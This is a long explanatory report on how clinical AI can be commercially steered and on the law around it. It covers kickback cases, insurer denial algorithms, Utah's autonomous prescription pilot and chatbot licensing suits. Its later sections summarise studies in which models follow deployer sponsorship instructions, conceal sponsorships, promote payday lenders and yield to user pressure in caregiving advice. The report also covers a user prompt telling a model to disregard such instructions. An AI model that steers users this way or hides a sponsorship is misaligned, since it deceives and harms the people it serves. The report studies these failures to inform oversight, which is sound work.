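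Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case while Practice Fusion met certain conditions. The agreement did not ban sponsored alerts, but it required the company to have an independent organisation approve any such alert before doctors saw it. The company also had to publish documents about the scheme.

The charges came under the Anti-Kickback Statute, a federal law that makes it a crime to take payment for recommending or arranging purchases that a federal health programme will cover. Prosecutors had to prove the payment and its purpose, but not that any doctor had lost control of a decision. The corporate practice rule would have been a poor fit because it is state law, which federal prosecutors do not enforce, and because Practice Fusion did not own the practices or employ their doctors, who made every prescribing decision themselves.

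Kickback law also has a large gap, because it depends on a payment. If one company owns both the clinics and the imaging centre, it can make its software favour the centre without paying anyone. The federal statute also does not apply when patients pay for their scans themselves or through private insurance. The opioid maker had to buy its influence from a software company, which left records of sales pitches and payments, whereas a deployer that profits from its own system's advice can get the same influence by changing a setting.

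### Software that decides while a clinician signs

In other arrangements the software produces a decision and a licensed clinician approves it. The law protects the clinician's judgment, but the clinician may use little judgment in approving the decision. The best-known examples come from health insurers, which decide whether to pay for care that a patient's doctor has recommended.

One such tool, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. It came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). They alleged that UnitedHealth had used the forecasts to cut off care that doctors considered necessary, told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the forecast,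 and disciplined those who didn't.

The complaint also alleged that about nine in ten appeals succeeded but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,982 denials in place. This suggests that an insurer could save a good deal of money from mistakes that few people challenge. The share of all denials that were wrong may be lower than nine in ten, though, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

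UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide and that doctors made the coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the families continue with claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith, because UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff or doctors would make coverage decisions. The surviving claims therefore depend on what this insurer promised, not on a general rule against letting software decide, so an insurer that had promised nothing would be harder to sue.

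California adopted a general rule, SB 1120, in September 2024. Under the statute, only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary, and that person must consider the patient's own history and the treating clinician's recommendation. The software must take account of the patient's individual circumstances and may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and state regulators may inspect it. These rules are stricter than the requirement Samuels describes, which is that a human review coverage decisions made by AI.

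The rules about the software come closer to a ban on steering than anything in the corporate practice statutes, because a regulator could use them to examine how an insurer had configured its tool. But they apply only to insurers' reviews of care, so they don't cover a clinic chain. They probably would not have helped the patients in the UnitedHealth case either. Those patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for the federal government, and federal law overrides most state regulation of such plans.

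Requiring human review offers some protection, because the reviewer may notice a problem that the data don't show and could lose their licence for a bad decision. An Arizona appeal court held in 1997 that an insurer's medical director had made a medical decision when he refused to approve a gallbladder operation, so the state's medical board had authority over him.

The requirement can't ensure that doctors pay attention when they review a case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna answered that the process sped up payment for routine tests and that patients had already had the treatment. A review that short would almost certainly violate SB 1120, since nobody can consider a patient's history in a second, but a regulator would need the insurer's logs to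 detect it.

In a letter to Utah's AI office, Public Citizen (2026) warns that institutions often press professionals to approve AI recommendations quickly, which makes a doctor's supervision a formality. It wants medical boards to demand records of when clinicians override the software. These records would help, but a doctor who rarely overrides the software may be careless or may have very good software. Independent doctors would have to review a sample of the same cases to tell which.

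The corporate practice rule could help a clinician in this position if the pressure came from a clinic. A company that made a doctor approve sixty AI treatment plans an hour would be setting her workload, which the Medical Board of California already forbids. But the violation would be the quota, so the company could end it by slowing the pace, even if it left a self-serving instruction in the software. The advice would be just as slanted, although the doctor would have more time to read it.

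### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's agreement with Doctronic should eventually remove clinicians from individual decisions. The agreement rests on SB 149, a 2024 statute that created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and lets the office temporarily waive state requirements for companies that want to test AI. *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026) reports that, according to the office's director, Zach Boyd, the waiver can cover the law on the practice of medicine but "has no bearing" on federal law.

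Patients can use the service to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The software may not prescribe controlled substances, start new prescriptions or change a treatment plan, and it must refer complicated cases to a physician. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the fee is meant to cover identity checks and the retrieval of medical records.

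The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases of review. In Phase One, a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, a physician reviews every renewal soon after it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Three, clinicians check only a random sample.

Accounts differ on how much clinicians must review. According to Healthesystems, a clinician reviews every decision in both Phase One, which covers the first 250 patients, and Phase Two, which covers the next 1,000. Medical Economics reports that physicians must review 250 decisions in each class of drug before the software can act alone in that class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check only 10% of cases in Phase Two. If that is right, clinicians might review renewals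 for about 100 of the 1,000 patients.

According to Drug Topics (2026), the prescription will carry the name of a Doctronic physician even after the software starts deciding alone. That physician would be much like a nominal owner, and it would be hard to argue that a company had interfered with the judgment of a doctor who never saw the case.

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, eleven of the board's fourteen members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and make sure the medicine still works. Without these checks, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years. The board added that "AI or other financial motivations" must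 not override the duty to protect patients.

Officials refused the next day. They pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was only advisory. They also objected that the board should have deliberated in a public meeting. They replied that the state had no financial interest in the outcome, but did not discuss Doctronic's financial interest, which is the one relevant to steering.

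The results for the first five months call for some caution because Doctronic's own physicians supplied them. Fierce Healthcare reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The software declined to renew in the other 28%, and the physicians thought 31% of these refusals were too cautious. So for every 100 requests, the software was more willing to renew than the physician about six times and less willing about nine times.

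Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The physicians' reviews give it a good clinical reason to do so. But the change would also bring in more fees, and no one could tell from the new approval rate alone which reason had led to it. A company that also sold the drugs would have a much stronger incentive to make the same change.

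The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents in about the first three months, though outside testers found weaknesses that a user might deliberately exploit. In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the law professor Michelle Mello criticised the lack of a plan for independent evaluation. The state has since begun an independent review and formed a joint working group with the board. Mello also pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system, although, according to Drug Topics, the company has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable.

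The software known as the first autonomous prescriber was still not acting alone in early November 2026. Its pilot remained in the initial phase, in which a licensed practitioner authorises every request (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). By October, Utah had added pilots with three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

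If the pilot reaches Phase Three, the corporate practice rule will have almost no clinician's judgment left to protect, and the state will have waived the licensing requirements that might have stopped the company. The remaining control is the agreement, which requires Doctronic to report every month and lets the state change or cancel the pilot. The safeguards that officials described to the board concern the software's safety and scope. They could catch steering that led to dangerous renewals, but could easily miss steering towards a safe but needlessly expensive service.

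### Suits that treat chatbots as unlicensed doctors

Most companies have no waiver like Doctronic's. In 2026 a state and several private plaintiffs accused AI companies of practising a profession without a licence, or of letting their chatbots do so.

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies in early May. The company runs Character.AI, a platform where users create chatbots with invented personalities. A state investigator had searched the platform for "psychiatry" and found Emilie, a character with about 45,000 user interactions. He told the chatbot he felt sad and tired. Emilie suggested that he might be depressed, claimed to be a psychiatrist trained at Imperial College London, and gave him a false Pennsylvania licence number.

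The state is relying on its ordinary medical licensing law. One section forbids people to pass themselves off as licensed practitioners, and another lets a court stop unlawful practice even if no patient has been harmed (Athni, 2026, *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals*). The state therefore does not have to prove that the advice caused an injury, which is the hardest part of many medical cases.

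Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional and that it tells users so in a disclaimer in every chat. It could also argue that a user created Emilie. Randi Seigel, a lawyer whom Payne interviewed, said the case raises the question of how far a developer must police what users do with its product. A deployer that wrote the instructions itself would not have this second defence.

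Pennsylvania has asked the Commonwealth Court for a preliminary injunction, according to the law firm Dechert. In late June, Athni still described the suit as an early test of whether licensing law can apply to chatbots without new legislation.

Private plaintiffs have made a similar argument against OpenAI. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued the company in San Francisco in July 2026. He had asked ChatGPT about his chronic health problems and uploaded X-rays and laboratory results. The complaint, which Tech Justice Law (2026) published, alleges that the chatbot diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate, and wrote him a personal recovery plan. The chatbot also allegedly convinced him that seeking medical care was unnecessary and might kill him. He then had a near-fatal pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

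OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT is not designed to replace a health professional (*ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man*, 2026). The suit was new in July, and its claims were still allegations. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* advised businesses to tighten their practices before such claims "mature into settled law".

An earlier suit over a fatal overdose also claimed that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by recommending doses. Its other claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Those claims could succeed even if the court decided that software can't practise medicine. Outside health care, the insurer Nippon Life made a similar argument in March, accusing OpenAI of the unlicensed practice of law after someone used ChatGPT to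 conduct a lawsuit, as National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) describes.

These suits show that a company may face more legal risk when it removes the clinician. Practice Fusion's doctors shielded it from any claim that it was practising medicine, whereas OpenAI had no doctor between its chatbot and Winters. But this risk has little to do with steering. The plaintiffs complain of false credentials and dangerous advice, not of advice that favoured something the company sold. If giving personal medical advice is unlawful practice, a chatbot that gives it breaks the law whether it is honest or sends every patient to its owner's imaging centre.

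Newer statutes on impersonation are even narrower. Athni lists an Oregon law that stops AI systems from using nursing titles, a Tennessee law against posing as a mental health professional, and California's AB 489, which bars AI from using letters such as "MD" and prohibits designs that falsely imply the user is communicating with a licensed clinician. A company could comply with all three by renaming its chatbot, without changing its commercial instructions.

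A doctor may still be responsible even if the patient asked a chatbot first. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) argue in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that malpractice law may come to require clinicians to ask patients whether they have received prescribing advice from AI. They cite a test in which ChatGPT found no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and verapamil, a heart medicine, although the combination is dangerous. A duty to ask would help clinicians catch some bad advice, but only for patients who go on to see one.

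### Could the corporate practice rule ban autonomous clinical AI?

*United Medical Service*, the Illinois case about the Chicago clinic, supports Samuels's suggestion that states use the corporate practice rule against autonomous clinical AI. If software diagnoses and prescribes, the company that owns it is practising medicine. If a company may not practise medicine through licensed doctors, it has an even weaker case for doing so through software, since nobody involved has a licence.

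This is a natural reading of the old cases, but it faces several difficulties. A court would first have to decide that the software was practising medicine and not just supplying information. Rachel Sher, another lawyer in Payne's article, expects the Pennsylvania court to ask whether the chatbot was meant to give actual medical advice or more general guidance. Companies have learned to describe their products both ways. Athni notes that Doctronic markets itself as an AI doctor but denies in its disclaimers that it practises medicine.

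Legislators can also set the ban aside, as Utah's did when they authorised waivers. Legislators made exceptions for hospitals and HMOs when they wanted what those organisations offered, and a shortage of doctors could persuade them to do the same for AI. Even where the ban still applied, it would not cover the other arrangements, so a company could add a clinician to approve the software's decisions and continue to steer them.

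In a November 2026 policy, the AMA holds that an AI system cannot be a licensed physician. Its press release distinguishes AI, as a tool that supports health care, from the practice of medicine. In August, the AMA had published a framework in which it insisted that doctors remain central to care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*).

The AMA's position on how much independence AI might gain is less clear. Its framework for AI agents requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. So the association may be willing to let software do more clinical work as the evidence improves, provided a physician holds the licence and answers for the result.

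Critics of the AMA's record on competition will see doctors defending their work again, and they have a point. Bressman opposes Utah's approach but thinks AI should have a form of licence, with common standards for entry and continuing checks afterwards. He argues that generative AI, which can both interpret test results and advise on doses, is more like a clinician than a pacemaker.

The AMA's position only partly solves the problem of steering, because physicians were in charge of every prescription that followed a Practice Fusion alert.

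### What federal device regulation checks

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software as a medical device if it is meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but not if it offers only general wellness information. By May 2026 the agency had approved 1,430 AI-enabled devices. Bressman noted in April that no approved device used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots.

Software that advises clinicians can fall outside device regulation. To qualify, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care*, it must work with medical information rather than images or signals, support a professional's decision without directing it, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

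The last condition lets the doctor check the software's reasons, which would help against a recommendation with no medical basis but might not expose steering. The government alleged that Practice Fusion's sponsors had chosen the guidelines behind their alerts. A doctor who checked such an alert might find a genuine guideline that supported it, but not learn why the software had relied on that guideline instead of another.

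Autonomous prescribing software is harder to exempt because no professional reviews its reasons. Bressman concludes that Doctronic's service meets the FDA's own definition of a device. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Payne there was a "high likelihood" that Utah and Doctronic had not complied with federal law. Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing belongs to the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, says a product can practise medicine and still be a device.

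The dispute has had little practical effect so far. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A bill in Congress, which was still in committee in April, would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval. Bressman takes the bill as a sign that present law is at best unsettled.

Stricter enforcement would make clinical AI safer but would do little about commercial steering. The FDA's review is meant to establish that a product is safe and works for its intended purpose, not that its advice is unaffected by the owner's financial interests. Samuels adds that the agency built its process for products that stay the same, while a deployer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. The FDA would have reason to act if a new prompt made the software miss fractures. But software instructed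 to send every patient with a sore knee to the company's own imaging centre could still pass the same safety tests, because the scans there would be just as accurate.

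## How can a deployer steer a clinical AI, and do the models resist?

A deployer can use the system prompt to tell a clinical AI to favour the company's own imaging centre, and a safety test could easily miss that instruction. The deployer can also introduce such a preference by choosing which documents the system can search, what further training the model gets, when the system raises an alarm, which services it can offer and which model it runs on. All these controls have ordinary clinical uses, and the evidence they leave for an investigator ranges from a readable sentence to almost nothing.

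Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, suggest a way to measure the effect of any of these interventions. They define commercial influence as the probability that a system recommends something with the commercial intervention in place, minus the probability that it would recommend the same thing to the same person without it. Suppose a service sends 60% of patients with knee pain for a scan under its present instructions, but would send only 45% without those instructions. The influence is then 15 percentage points.

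An auditor could find this figure by running the same invented patients through the versions with and without the influence, and would not have to prove anyone's motive. But for some kinds of steering, a version without the influence may not exist.

### Six places to intervene

Editing the system prompt is the easiest way to steer a system, and the easiest to audit. A deployer can add "for knee pain, prioritise our imaging centre" in a minute and delete it just as quickly. The patient sees only the advice, but an auditor can read the instruction if the deployer hands over the prompt and has kept the old versions. A cautious deployer might instead use vaguer wording, such as "emphasise convenient, coordinated care", which could have a similar effect and would be much easier to defend in court.

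Many clinical systems search a collection of documents before they answer, and whoever controls the collection can leave things out. Precision AQ's *What Physicians See When They Search Your Drug*, an article from a drug marketing firm, describes a doctor who asks about cardiovascular outcomes and gets a summary based largely on a competitor's three-year-old study, possibly because the platform hasn't yet indexed a newer trial. The firm has an interest in worrying drug companies, and the gap it describes could be innocent, but a deployer could create the same gap on purpose. Every citation would be genuine, so a doctor who checked the references would find nothing wrong, as with some of Practice Fusion's alerts. To find the gap, an auditor would need a list of everything the system could search and someone who knew the field well enough to notice a missing trial.

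A deployer can change the model itself by training it further. A chain of orthopaedic clinics might train a model on the notes of its busiest surgeons. If those surgeons operated too readily, the model would probably learn to recommend surgery too readily. An auditor would have no instruction to read and would have to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's.

A model may favour certain products even before a deployer steers it. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five leading models overwhelmingly favoured familiar drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, these choices would have made medicines substantially more expensive. The researchers linked the preference to name recognition and online visibility, so it could have arisen without anyone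 paying for it.

An alert threshold is the score at which a system warns a clinician or tells a patient to seek care. Suppose a home-monitoring service scores its heart patients every day and tells anyone above 70 to book a visit at the company's clinic. This produces 200 visits a day, and lowering the threshold to 60 produces 500. Some of the extra 300 patients will be seriously ill, so the company can defend the change as caution. An insurer with the opposite incentive could raise the threshold and say it was avoiding needless visits. An auditor could find the threshold immediately, but would need doctors to judge whether the extra visits caught enough illness to justify them. Doctronic would face the same question if it adjusted its software to approve more prescription renewals.

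The tools a system can use also limit its advice. If a booking tool lists only the company's own physiotherapists, the model may pick the best one on the list and still miss a better one nearby, and the patient can't see who was left out.

Tools from other companies can contain advertisements. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, examined 101,363 public servers that supply tools to AI agents and found evidence of advertising on only 579 (0.57%). But only 9.3% of the adverts they collected carried an explicit sponsored label, and almost two-thirds of the links hid their destination. On about half of the servers that returned adverts, the company running the server had inserted them. The study did not focus on clinical tools, but a hospital that connected its system to a tool containing adverts could pass on a hidden one without knowing it.

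Finally, the deployer chooses the model. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) compares the mental health advice of 41 models. Overall, 11% of responses included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations, but 91% of Qwen 3.5 Plus's responses did. A company that wanted patients to rely on its service might prefer a model that rarely adds the disclaimer.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) raises the more serious possibility that a model has an implicit preference for aggressive treatment that neither doctors nor patients can see. A surgical chain could try several models and keep the one that recommends surgery most often. Nothing in the system prompt would reveal this, and the company could say it chose the model for its accuracy.

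Qiu and Mei rank four kinds of influence from easiest to hardest to detect: naming a product, framing the options, redirecting what the user does next, and shaping what the user wants over time. A patient might notice that a service keeps naming the company's imaging centre, but is much less likely to notice that it describes scans as "reassuring" and exercise as "slow", or that a year of such answers has made a scan seem the normal response to a sore knee. Qiu and Mei found that both advertising systems and research on detecting adverts concentrate on named products.

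### The sponsored flight and the payday loan

Some of the most detailed evidence on how models respond to a deployer's commercial instructions comes from flight booking. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of 23 models. In the system prompt, the researchers told each model that it worked for a booking company with sponsorship deals and asked it to prioritise the sponsoring airlines. They worded this as a suggestion, not an order, to see what the models would do with some discretion.

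The user then asked for a flight. The model could recommend a sponsored one or another that cost roughly half as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so that a model's preference for a particular airline would not distort the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

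In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops, but the models misled users by failing to disclose the sponsorship in, on average, 65% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight.

The payday loan test had the most at stake for the user. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt instructed the model to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, when doing so was "necessary for the user's benefit". A model could therefore leave the lenders out without breaking its instructions. Of the ten models tested, only Claude 4.5 Opus consistently left them out.

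| Model | Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | Mentioned a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | up to 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | 60% or more |

The middle column counts only replies that mentioned a sponsored flight after the user had asked for a different one.

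No model protected the user in all three tests. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested a payday lender and hardly ever described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted. But it recommended the more expensive flight in more than a quarter of trials, and it almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned a sponsored alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight most often but was the most open about the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 suggested payday lenders in 71% of trials, but when a student asked for help with a maths problem, it solved the problem and never mentioned the sponsored study services.

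Claude's results are the most relevant to a clinic. Claude refused to recommend a payday loan that would clearly hurt the user, but sometimes recommended a flight that only cost more. An instruction to send patients to the company's own imaging centre is more like the flight than the loan.

Wu and colleagues also found that, on average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of apparently wealthy customers and 48.6% of apparently poor ones. A clinical system might similarly recommend more to a patient who seemed to have generous insurance, though this experiment can't show that.

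The researchers separated the reasons for a recommendation by fitting a statistical model with three parts: a baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, a weight on the cost to the user relative to the user's wealth, and a weight on the company's commission. Most of the AI models had a substantial baseline tendency and took some account of the user's wealth, but the size of the commission had a less consistent effect. So an instruction can work even if the AI model isn't told how much the company will gain.

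A deployer can also tell a model to put users first. When the researchers did this, many models recommended the expensive flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, often over 90% of the time, even when instructed to serve only the customer. A law that only required deployers to add "put the patient first" to their system prompts could therefore fail, or even backfire with some models, so regulators would have to test what the system recommends.

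### Asking for a table

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the experiments with twelve models. Ten were open models, which anyone can download and run, and two were OpenAI models from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%.

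The researchers then tried four short additions to the user's message. The most effective was a request to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut sponsored recommendations to 1.0% on the open models and to zero on the OpenAI models. On the open models, telling the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors cut the rate to 3.7%, but asking it to act as an independent travel adviser cut the rate only to 20.1%.

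The user's request for a table cut GPT-4o's rate to zero, whereas an instruction in the booking site's system prompt to serve only the customer cut it from 45% to 26%.

A patient would find this harder to copy. The flight request worked with a complete list of options and an instruction to decide on price. A patient with knee pain can ask for a table of treatments, but may not know whether any are missing. If the deployer has steered the system through its sources or its booking tool, the table will probably leave out the same options as the original advice. Asking for the "cheapest acceptable" treatment also leaves the system to decide which treatments are acceptable, which is the hard part. The request might still help with a simpler choice, such as where to have a scan the patient's doctor has already ordered.

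The payday loan results were worse than the flight results. The open models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues argue that someone in financial distress cannot shop around, so only the developer's safety training could protect them. A frightened patient may also be unable to shop around, and so depend on the same protection.

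The researchers counted these promotions with a program that searched each reply for the lenders' names or phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against payday loans would count as a promotion. They checked 30 random replies by hand and estimated that such mistakes inflated the count by less than 2%. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be nearly 10% even if the check found no mistakes, but the models would still have promoted the lenders in the great majority of trials.

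### How small coding choices changed the results

Maier and colleagues had trouble reproducing the original figures from the paper's description alone. Both teams used a second AI model, the judge, to classify each reply. At first Maier's team limited the judge's output to 64 tokens, or word fragments. Some judges used all 64 on reasoning and produced no classification, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of roughly 65%.

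Another mistake made the models look far more honest than they were. The judge read the models' internal reasoning as well as their replies to the user, so it counted sponsors mentioned only in the reasoning as disclosed. This put the rate of undisclosed sponsorship at 3%, compared with about 96% in the original paper. The program also stored blank replies for several models because their answers arrived in an unexpected field. The researchers warn that each of these faults moved a result by tens of percentage points and that none was visible in the published description.

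Even with the corrected code, the results depended on which judge classified the replies. Three judges classified the same 1,000 replies, and their rates of sponsored recommendations were 47%, 65% and 71%. They differed even more on whether a reply had disclosed the sponsorship, so the middle column of the table above is the least reliable. With all three judges, though, asking for a comparison table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations.

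A state that limited how far a deployer could steer its system would face the same problem. Unless the law specified the test cases, the judge and the code, a company could pass or fail depending on the judge.

### Drug adverts in clinical cases

Neither flight study involved patients, and developers have since released newer models. A closer test appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 models 33 cases written by physicians. The team sometimes put a real, clearly labelled drug advert immediately before the case, without changing the patient's details or the treatment options.

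The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advert and 47.6% with it. Qiu and Mei measure the advert's influence as the difference, 12.6 percentage points, so roughly one response in eight changed to the advertised drug for no medical reason. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), an article on a French medical AI site, adds that the advert described the drug but did not ask the model to recommend it. A deployer's instruction would ask for the recommendation, so it might have a larger effect, but this study did not test one.

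The effect of the adverts varied widely between developers. The French article reports that they shifted the choices of the three Gemini models by more than 20 points and those of OpenAI's models by between 3 and 18. The adverts had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models in the test. In four combinations of model and drug, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it. The team used models from February 2026, so these rankings may already be out of date.

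The adverts did not clearly increase recommendations of poor drugs or unsupported supplements. They mostly changed which drug the models recommended when several were appropriate. This is reassuring about safety, but it means a doctor reviewing a recommendation would usually have no medical reason to question it. In a subset of responses written as free text, the models mentioned the advert only 29.9% of the time, although they often repeated its claims. A patient could therefore end up with a more expensive drug without anyone noticing the advert's effect. The researchers did not study whether real prescriptions or costs changed.

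*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on a related problem, pressure from users. The models advised simulated caregivers of children, older adults and animals. Some caregivers asked for care that was worse for the patient. The researchers took cases in which a model had answered a neutral question appropriately and counted how often its advice became inappropriate over five exchanges. Claude Sonnet 5's advice became inappropriate in 7.1% of cases in its first response, 42.0% by the second and 70.2% by the fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol's advice did so in 33.9% of cases by the fifth exchange, and in 65.2% when the caregiver also stressed practical difficulties.

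These results make it unsafe to assume that newer models will stick to good clinical advice under any kind of pressure. They don't show how the same models would treat a deployer's instructions, because the pressure came from the person asking for advice. But a patient and a deployer may push in the same direction. For example, many people with a sore knee want a scan, which is also what a company that sells scans would want for them.

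### Clinical services that sell advertising

Drug companies already advertise on AI services for doctors. OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions using material from publishers such as the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the JAMA Network. It is free for registered American clinicians because advertising and venture capital pay for it, according to Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*. Precision AQ says OpenEvidence reaches more than 430,000 US physicians a day, roughly 40% of the profession.

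Advertisers pay a high price for this audience. *OpenEvidence vs Doximity*, by the investment research firm Sacra, estimates that drug and device companies pay $70 to $150 or more for every thousand times an advert appears. An advertiser can recover that cost by changing very few prescriptions for an expensive drug.

EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports that Doximity also accepts targeted drug adverts, but UpToDate, an older reference service, does not. It also cites figures in which 12% of clinicians said AI significantly influenced their clinical decisions and 61% said it influenced them to some degree.

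None of this shows that OpenEvidence's advertisers influence its answers. An advert beside an answer may persuade the doctor who reads it, as an advert in a medical journal might. The *Lancet Digital Health* study instead tested adverts placed in the model's input. If OpenEvidence keeps its adverts out of that input, the results don't apply to it directly. It is unclear whether anyone outside the company has tested this.

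Doctors can partly check the service's answers. *OpenEvidence*, a review by a librarian and a library assistant, notes that the service's chief executive calls it a search engine that always provides sources (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026). Those sources would help a doctor spot an unsupported claim, but not a slanted choice between well-supported drugs.

A better test would run a system with and without promotional content and compare its recommendations, as the Mount Sinai team advises AI developers and health systems to do. Hospitals will soon have more reason to ask for such tests. In December 2026, Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* that OpenEvidence was offering hospitals free system-wide deployment connected to their electronic health records. Even if a hospital that accepts never writes a self-serving instruction, it will be giving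 its doctors a service whose supplier earns money from drug companies.

### What developers allow deployers to do

A developer can try to prevent steering by training its models to resist it and by setting rules for the companies that deploy them. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's published Model Spec describe how each company wants its models to behave, including how they should treat instructions from deployers and users.

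Rules of this kind have to distinguish restricting a model from turning it against its user. Suppose a pharmacy tells its AI system not to discuss other pharmacies' prices. If the system tells a patient that it can't help with that question, the patient can look elsewhere. Now suppose the pharmacy tells the system to say that a drug has no generic version when a cheaper generic is available. The patient has no reason to look elsewhere and pays too much.

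Many commercial instructions fall between these two. The pharmacy might tell its system to recommend the branded drug and never mention generics. Everything the system says could be true, and the pharmacy could call the instruction a limit on which products the system discusses. But a patient who asks for all the options will probably assume the answer is complete. A restriction does much less harm when the user knows about it. In the flight experiments, the models often left out the sponsorship, a fact that would have given users a reason to be careful.

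A developer can't simply train its models to ignore deployers. Maier and colleagues point to research on an "instruction hierarchy", in which the model gives system prompts priority over users' messages. This priority helps a hospital stop users from talking its system out of a safety rule, but it is also much of the reason a model follows a commercial instruction in the system prompt. The model has to tell safety rules from commercial instructions, and the payday loan results suggest that developers have taught this very unevenly.

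Developers' public promises on advertising are clearer, but they mainly cover the developers' own products. Qiu and Mei collected the policies in force in May 2026. OpenAI said adverts in ChatGPT would appear below the answer, clearly labelled, and would not influence it. Anthropic said Claude would remain free of adverts and advertisers would not influence its responses. A clinic chain that builds its own service on one of these models offers a different product to different users, so its patients shouldn't assume the same promise applies.

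A developer can also change its own rules at any time, just as a deployer can change a system prompt. Patients have no vote and may not hear about the change. Commercial pressure on developers can be strong. According to Maier and colleagues, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026 and within six weeks was reportedly earning money from them at an annual rate of about $100 million. Because developers sell their models to deployers, a developer that refused to let clinics promote their own services might lose those clinics to a competitor with looser rules. A developer that owned a pharmacy or had a partnership with a drug company could also profit from steering directly.

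Open models weaken the developer's control further. A deployer can download one, then run and retrain it on its own computers, and the developer may never know how it is used. Wu and colleagues argue that regulators should hold the websites that deploy chatbots accountable for what they recommend, not just the companies that supply the models. Their results support this, because most models recommended the expensive flight less often when the deployer told them to put the customer first.

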